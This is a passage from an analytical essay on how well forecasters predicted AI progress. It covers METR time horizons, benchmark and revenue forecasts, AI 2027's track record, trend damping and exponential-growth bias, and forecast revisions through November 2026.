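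The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 60 percent chance for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these answers is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts for it could be scored.

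Cotra, who came third, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her answers were somewhat too bullish on benchmarks and much too bearish on revenue, which she noted is the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Her being too bullish on benchmarks only loosely matches the survey as a whole, where the median forecast was too low more often than too high.

AI Digest has repeated the exercise for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey closed on 25 January. Nobody can fully score the forecasts until the year ends.

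### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions about AI every month. In a wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked how long the METR time horizon at 80 percent success would be by the end of the year. The best published figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

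These forecasts imply a growth rate. From 20 April to the end of December is 8.4 months, and

*log₂(3.4 / 1.5) = 1.18 doublings*

so the expert forecast has the time horizon doubling every 8.4/1.18 = 7.1 months. That is almost exactly the trend METR reported in 2025 for the years since 2019. The table shows what other doubling times would have given.

| Rule, starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
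|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days (METR's estimate of the pace since 2024) | 10.9 hours |

The median panelist in effect chose the long-run trend over the recent one. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, already almost as high as the panel's forecast for the whole of 2026.

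Much of that miss came from the starting value. METR had tested Mythos in March, so the 1.5 hours was already out of date when the survey opened. From 3.1 hours on 8 May, the seven-month trend gives 6.7 hours by the end of the year and the four-month trend gives 12. Updating the starting value raises the forecast by about one doubling, as much as switching from the seven-month trend to the four-month one. The AI Digest survey also used outdated starting values. Its revenue figure was four months old, and its first respondents saw a SWE-bench score of 55 percent from before OpenAI announced o3.

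METR has not yet published a year-end figure, and Kinniment and colleagues warn that the best models are getting harder to measure. If Naam's indirect estimate for September, 26.7 hours at 80 percent success, is right, the panel's forecast was three doublings too low.

The expert panel extrapolated the trend for eight months ahead but assumed strong mean reversion over four years. The median expert gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at 80 percent success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from 1.5 hours gives September 2027. For the experts' eight-month and four-year medians to be consistent, the doubling time would have to lengthen from seven months in 2026 to between 29 and 39 months afterwards, depending on when in 2030 the milestone falls. These medians come from separate questions, and few individual experts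 may hold exactly that view.

The forecasts from an earlier wave had proved wrong sooner. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, matching the 2030 forecast within a few weeks.

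A reader's comment under that post makes the miss look less dramatic. The test then had 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33 percent, but with so few problems that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored several of its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists did, but it reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. His forecast of 6 hours for the 80 percent time horizon was better than the median forecast.

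Whether a rule would have done better on FrontierMath depends on where the trend line starts. The score rose from 2 percent in December 2024 to 40.7 percent a year later. Extending that rise in log-odds for nine more months gives 91 percent for September 2026. But o3 raised the score from 2 to 24 percent within that same December, and a line starting from 24 percent gives only 55 percent. Two people applying the same rule with starting dates a few weeks apart would have made forecasts 36 points apart.

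Revenue forecasts were again too low. By Todd's account, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Use of AI at work also exceeded expectations, but by less. Most panelists expected workers to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 percent, half a doubling higher.

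A review written in October of forecasts for December will find underestimates but miss some overestimates, because a quantity that is still rising can pass a forecast early but cannot fall short of one until the deadline. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

For some milestones, forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although nobody has formally validated the result yet. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something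 new. AI's earlier results on unsolved problems were all zero, so a trend line would have been flat and a no-change forecast would have done no better than the researchers.

### Forecasters who expected acceleration

Forecasters who expected progress to outpace the trend also made predictions that can be checked. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included many dated numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on these measures ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, so changes that took a year in the scenario took about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75 percent, and Todd puts it at 70 to 90 percent.

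The scenario's errors were uneven. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. It predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded themselves, and the result depends on how they average. Counting each prediction separately gives 75 or 84 percent instead of 65, although they consider that a worse indicator.

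They also found an error in the graph of METR time horizons published with *AI 2027*. Progress in the 80 percent time horizon was at 66 percent of the pace in the graph, but at 104 percent of the pace of a central trajectory from the model they had intended to plot. The gap between *AI 2027* and reality that critics noticed in August 2025 therefore came partly from this error, though readers at the time could only have used the published curve.

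According to Todd, heads of AI companies had also been too optimistic, but only a little. He suggests that anyone who expected what they promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen would have done well. He is describing AI models over the past 18 months; car makers' promises about self-driving vehicles were much less accurate.

In early 2025 Todd could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue or "revert to the mean", so he often forecast halfway between the two. Cotra made a similar compromise in January 2026, and both forecasters' predictions were too low. Splitting the difference is sensible when the two outcomes seem equally likely, and it would have looked wise if growth had slowed.

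### Correlated questions and one fast period

These studies provide less evidence than their number of questions suggests. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts, which favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, and anyone who underestimated those advances would have missed on every question. If the four outcomes count as a single event, the ratio is 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1.

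The same problem affects the comparison of priors. The most often scored forecasts of AI ability cover 2022 to 2026, when growth kept its pace or sped up. Anyone who leaned towards fast progress did well on them, whatever their reasoning. Nobody has scored a similar panel of forecasters through an AI slowdown.

A little evidence comes from before the boom. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions, looking from six months to more than six years ahead. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports no bias in the forecasts when all the questions are pooled, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic measures such as company valuations were slightly too high, by an amount that chance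 could explain.

People underestimated test scores even before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that the later misses are only an effect of one unusual period. The overestimates of computing power are harder to interpret because several of those questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with training AI.

Prieto found that the forecasts only narrowly beat chance, and found no clear difference in accuracy between questions resolving in less than a year and those resolving in about two years. Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic, with the outcome falling in the lowest tenth of the predicted range more often than between that tenth and the middle.

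Timing is a common weakness in yearly forecasts as well. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its 2023 prediction that a group would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year was too early. Its predictions up to 2024 were more accurate about what companies would build and sell than about investment, geopolitics or hardware. The report concedes that forecasting nothing unusual would have scored well, since most of its predictions concern rare events, so its hit rate cannot be compared with that of a no-change rule.

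Good short-run forecasters also disagree about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure the abilities that matter can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away.

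More questions from the 2022 tournament will be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and the experts at 9 percent.

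## Why forecasters divide

Forecasters who were about equally accurate on 2025 still disagree about the 2030s, so their disagreement probably has little to do with how well they know the data. Most of it comes from choices they make before extending any trend line, and some comes from habits they may not notice.

### AI as electricity or as an exponential

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a technology like electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products, which they argue can go no faster than organisations and institutions change. One of their precedents is the electrification of factories. Electricity hardly showed in productivity figures for nearly forty years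 after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign buildings and working routines to benefit from it.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, relied on trends in AI itself, along with wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. In their scenario, AI takes over coding early in 2027, speeds up AI research, and becomes superintelligent within the year. They called 2027 the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

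The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development. If AI can do most AI research, the electrification of factories is a poor precedent for progress in AI ability, because dynamos did not design better dynamos. It may still be a good precedent for the rest of the economy, where firms have to reorganise however good the models get.

So far the two reference classes have done well on different quantities. Todd notes that *AI 2027* projected the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion, or 0.8 doublings more, so customers have adopted AI faster than even that scenario assumed. But he also finds no large effect on GDP or employment yet, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this early. *AI 2027* also puts most of its economic upheaval after 2026, so the missing effect on GDP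 does little to show which view is right.

### Whether the line tracks usefulness

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who criticised extrapolation in his March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, can draw different conclusions from the same rising benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) outlines Lifland's method. The first step was to forecast when AI would saturate RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. The second was to estimate how long developers would need to get from that system to one that could handle real work at a leading AI company, by listing the gaps between the two and giving each a duration.

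Erdil thinks no current chart shows the important abilities, so there is no starting point for estimating when AI will gain them. In spring 2025, Lifland's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2031. Erdil put the chance that developers would find an algorithm as good as the brain's by 2030 at about 10 percent.

The choice of tasks matters a great deal even within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, examines software projects that need few new ideas and have results a program can easily check. An AI can write its own tests for such a project and keep correcting its work until it passes, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on these projects were about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, where he had expected a factor of 4.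 He estimated that horizons on randomly chosen work inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, those ratios give about six working weeks for the checkable projects and four to six hours for the ordinary work. Somebody who extrapolates from the first figure starts five or six doublings ahead of somebody who extrapolates from the second.

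Wiblin (2026) lists the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. Attempts to measure this gap are unusual, and include simulated vending machines and a real café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

Forecasters also disagree about how long a METR time horizon would have to be before it mattered. Greenblatt thinks AI research might start to speed up substantially at one month, at 80 percent reliability. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog thought about ten years would count as superhuman, because an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on software never does more than that. Going from one month to ten years takes 6.9 doublings, which would take four years at one doubling every seven months or 1.7 years at one every 89 days.

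The longer figure may not mean anything. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that last months involve other people. METR notes that a three-year time horizon could mean managing a three-year project with a boss's normal feedback or doing it entirely alone, and that its tasks cannot show which. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked the whole style of argument, and *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argued that the leading forecasts had done more to attract discussion than to reduce ignorance.

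The shape of the curve depends on what "length" means. If the length of a task is the time people need for it, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. The line can reach infinity by a finite date only if it bends upwards at some point. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, there will always be harder tasks and the line never has to bend. The AI Futures Project uses the first definition. In 2025 it gave 45 percent weight to faster-than-exponential growth, and it later thought it should have given more.

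### Extending the line or modelling its causes

A forecaster can extend METR's line without any view on what drives it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, tries to model the causes. In its model, ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. More able systems write more of the code and are better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste, so algorithms improve faster and the next system arrives sooner.

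One milestone in the model is the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A simplified version of the forecast starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. It assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 grows exponentially:

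*time to milestone = d · log₂((U\* − 1) / (U − 1))*

Here *U* is today's uplift, *U\** is the uplift at the milestone and *d* is the doubling time of the excess. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, used a doubling time of five months and a milestone uplift of 20. The table combines his figures with three values for today's uplift.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Time to automated coder |
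|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic staff's own estimates in April | 13 months |

The forecast date ranges from September 2027 to spring 2030 depending on one number, how much AI tools speed up programmers. Nobody has measured this well, and programmers are poor judges of it.

Larger forecasting models have more places for errors. In 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. He found a programming error that had made the forecast nine months too early. After the AI Futures Project addressed all the faults that he and another reader reported and made a few changes of its own, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. Errors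 can also make a forecast too late. The AI Futures Project cites an influential model by Tom Davidson in which correcting some key inputs moves the median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

titotal concluded that nobody should make life decisions on a model without a strong theory behind it or a good record against data, and declined to offer a rival forecast. Lifland replied that people cannot avoid the question. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to go to law school has in effect assumed that it is far away. His reply is a good argument for making some forecast, though a weaker one for making a complicated one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defends quantitative methods with a best guess that trend extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, and that supports a ruler at least as much as a simulation.

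Forecasters who model the causes of progress still disagree. Whitfill and colleagues also tied ability to compute and algorithms, but they assumed that AI would not take over research, and they projected a one-month METR time horizon only in 2033. In January 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model but used different settings and personal adjustments, and their medians for AI that matches top experts were four years apart.

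### Underestimating growth and flattening trends

The Foundation for American Innovation blamed "exponential blindness" for the repeated underestimates of AI. The experimental evidence for such a bias is strong. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to extend an exponentially growing series by intuition, such as a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the last, so the series passes 20,000 five steps later. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to answer with less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers about compound growth. About a third answered as if growth did not compound at all.

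Suppose a METR time horizon has risen from 2.5 to 5 hours in seven months. A forecaster who mistakes exponential growth for linear growth would add 2.5 hours every seven months and predict 15 hours after another 28 months, while doubling every seven months would give 80 hours.

A logarithmic chart straightens the curve but is harder to read. In a 2020 experiment by Romano and colleagues, 84 percent of people correctly answered a basic question about a graph of Covid-19 deaths when it used an ordinary scale, but only 41 percent did when it used a logarithmic one. Even professional forecasters make mistakes of this kind. Todd admits he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10 to 20 percent, and had been treating it as equal to a rise from 10 to 12.

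People who understand compounding well may still flatten a trend when they forecast it. Psychologists call this trend damping, and Harvey and Reimers tested three explanations for it in *Trend Damping* (2013). People might adjust too little from the last point, drift towards the average of the other series in the experiment, or have learned from experience that steep trends tend to fade. The first explanation failed because people shown shallow slopes made forecasts that were too steep, and adjusting too little would have made them too flat. The second was partly right, but people who saw only one series still damped it. Experience is therefore the likely source of much of the effect.

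Damping is a sensible response to ordinary series. People who damp a trend pull it towards a typical one, much as Pritchett and Summers' formula pulls a country's growth towards the world average, and damped rules did beat undamped ones on business data. Damping becomes an error when the series comes from a class in which trends persist, as they do in the costs of many technologies. A forecaster who damps AI's growth is therefore assuming, knowingly or not, that AI belongs to a class in which trends fade.

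In spring 2026, the expert panel forecast that the seven-month doubling would continue for the rest of the year, then assumed much slower growth up to 2030. The panel seems to have expected the trend to slow rather than to have overlooked compounding, because forecasters who ignored compounding would not have kept to the seven-month doubling for the rest of the year.

Forecasting tournaments also encourage caution. Superforecasters proved themselves mainly on geopolitical questions, many of which ask whether something dramatic will happen before a deadline. If nine in ten such questions resolve "no", always answering 10 percent earns a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50 percent (lower is better), so betting on the status quo works well. But for a quantity that keeps doubling, the status quo can mean either a constant level or a constant growth rate, and forecasters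 used to geopolitical questions may assume a constant level. This probably contributed to superforecasters' 2022 estimate of a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

### Incentives and company

Heads of AI companies raise money on the expectation of rapid progress, so their forecasts deserve less weight. The AI Futures Project has a different reason to favor near dates. Its November forecast appeared in a post that calls for a pause in frontier AI development, and a near date makes a pause seem more urgent. However, the group moved its dates later throughout 2025, even though this weakened its case and brought mocking headlines.

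Forecasters also face a less visible pressure towards caution. When Todd argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many readers accused him of falling for company hype, though several of his numbers turned out too low. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had also made early estimates more cautious, both Ajeya Cotra's and those of Joe Carlsmith, whose report put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 5 percent. The reader noted that both later moved in the same direction as opinion around them. Cotra had said that her changes came mostly from thinking and talking to people, not from events. This is weak evidence of social pressure, since people also hear good arguments in conversation.

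In 2021 Lifland discounted short forecasts because people who expect AI soon are more likely to join the field. By mid-2024 he had moved his median forecast earlier, which he attributed at least partly to spending time around people with shorter forecasts.

### How forecasters have moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for when AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table gives a selection. Its April 2026 row is calculated from the group's statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

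| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The two forecasts differed by 31 years in 2021 and by three years in April 2025. Most of the narrowing came from Lifland revising his forecast, at first because he had badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU.

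Some of the apparent movement came from comparing different statistics. In early 2026 several newspapers compared the most likely year in *AI 2027* with the group's new medians and reported a long delay. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its most likely year, so the two can differ by years even if nobody has changed their mind. However, Kokotajlo's own median did shift later by about three and a half years in the twelve months to January 2026.

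Greenblatt also lowered his forecast and later raised it. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He cut that to 15 percent in August, after GPT-5 fell well short of the 8-hour METR time horizon he had thought plausible. One reader asked whether he was inferring too much from a single model, which OpenAI might have built to be cheap to run. In spring 2026 he raised the figure to just under 30 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had exceeded his expectations, Opus 4.6 had then done so again, and he had watched AI systems complete checkable projects that would take a person months.

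The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier at about the same time. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had cut its estimate of the METR time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and after Opus 4.6 it lowered the time horizon it thought an automated coder would need.

The sharpest change came on 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of such an AI before 2029. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Later that month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent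 AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Sceptics have also revised their views. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", and two months later he called them "alien tools" that were rocking his profession. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* now has a 2026 note in which its author concedes he seems to have been wrong.

### Learning from a release

A single model release tells a forecaster a lot about how able AI is today but very little about how fast it is improving. Suppose the trend predicted a METR time horizon of 6 hours and the new model reaches 12. Farmer and Lafond's random walk with drift would raise the starting level of the forecast by the whole doubling. With seven years of data, it would raise the growth rate by only a seventh of a doubling a year, from 1.71 to 1.86 doublings a year. The table gives the time to a one-month METR time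 horizon under four responses to the new model.

| What the forecaster revises | Time to one month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 years |
| Today's level | 2.2 years |
| Today's level, and the growth rate over seven years | 2.0 years |
| Today's level, and the growth rate over the past year alone (3.7 doublings) | 1.0 year |

The first three rows differ by less than a year. The last row halves the remaining time by extrapolating from a short window, a method that failed for training compute after 2018 but worked for METR time horizons after February 2025.

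Greenblatt's 2026 revision passes this test fairly well. He had expected METR's time horizon to double every 170 days. Starting from GPT-5's score on METR's revised tasks, that rate gives about 7.5 hours by February 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The surprise was 0.7 doublings, smaller than METR's error bars, and he wrote that one model above expectations would not have changed his view much. He gave most weight to the run of surprises and to the large projects, which were new information of a different kind.

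The size of his swings isn't evidence of overreaction either. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that if a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, the squared changes in them should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question is settled, where *p* is the starting probability. For a starting probability of 25 percent, the total is 0.19, and moving from 25 to 15 and then to 30 percent accounts for 0.03 of it. Never revising a 25 percent forecast over four eventful years would be more suspicious.

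The November revision is harder to judge. It rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with about 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which matches 80 percent of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8). METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. If AI's share were the same, the speed-up from AI alone would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold.

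Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold or greater speed-up by November at under 4 percent. When a reading is that unlikely under a good model, either the model is wrong or the reading is partly noise, and a forecaster would normally allow for some of each. Allowing for noise is mean reversion in its original statistical sense, as when we assume that a student's best exam score overstates her ability. The group instead kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, and their median date for replacing the best researchers was February 2027. The date moved later when the group also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Its simpler extrapolations, some based on about a year of data, mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

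Forecasters accused of extrapolating from too short a window can reasonably reply that if AI has begun to speed up AI research, growth rates from before 2026 describe a process that no longer exists, so a longer record would be misleading. This argument depends entirely on the speed-up being real, and METR's estimate of it covers one company at one moment.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many of the November revisions were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He asks why forecasters were so sensitive to a few points on a graph. He also worries that some have overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance that an AI able to replace the best researchers arrives that year at somewhat under half, and advises against any plan that works only if it does or only if it doesn't.
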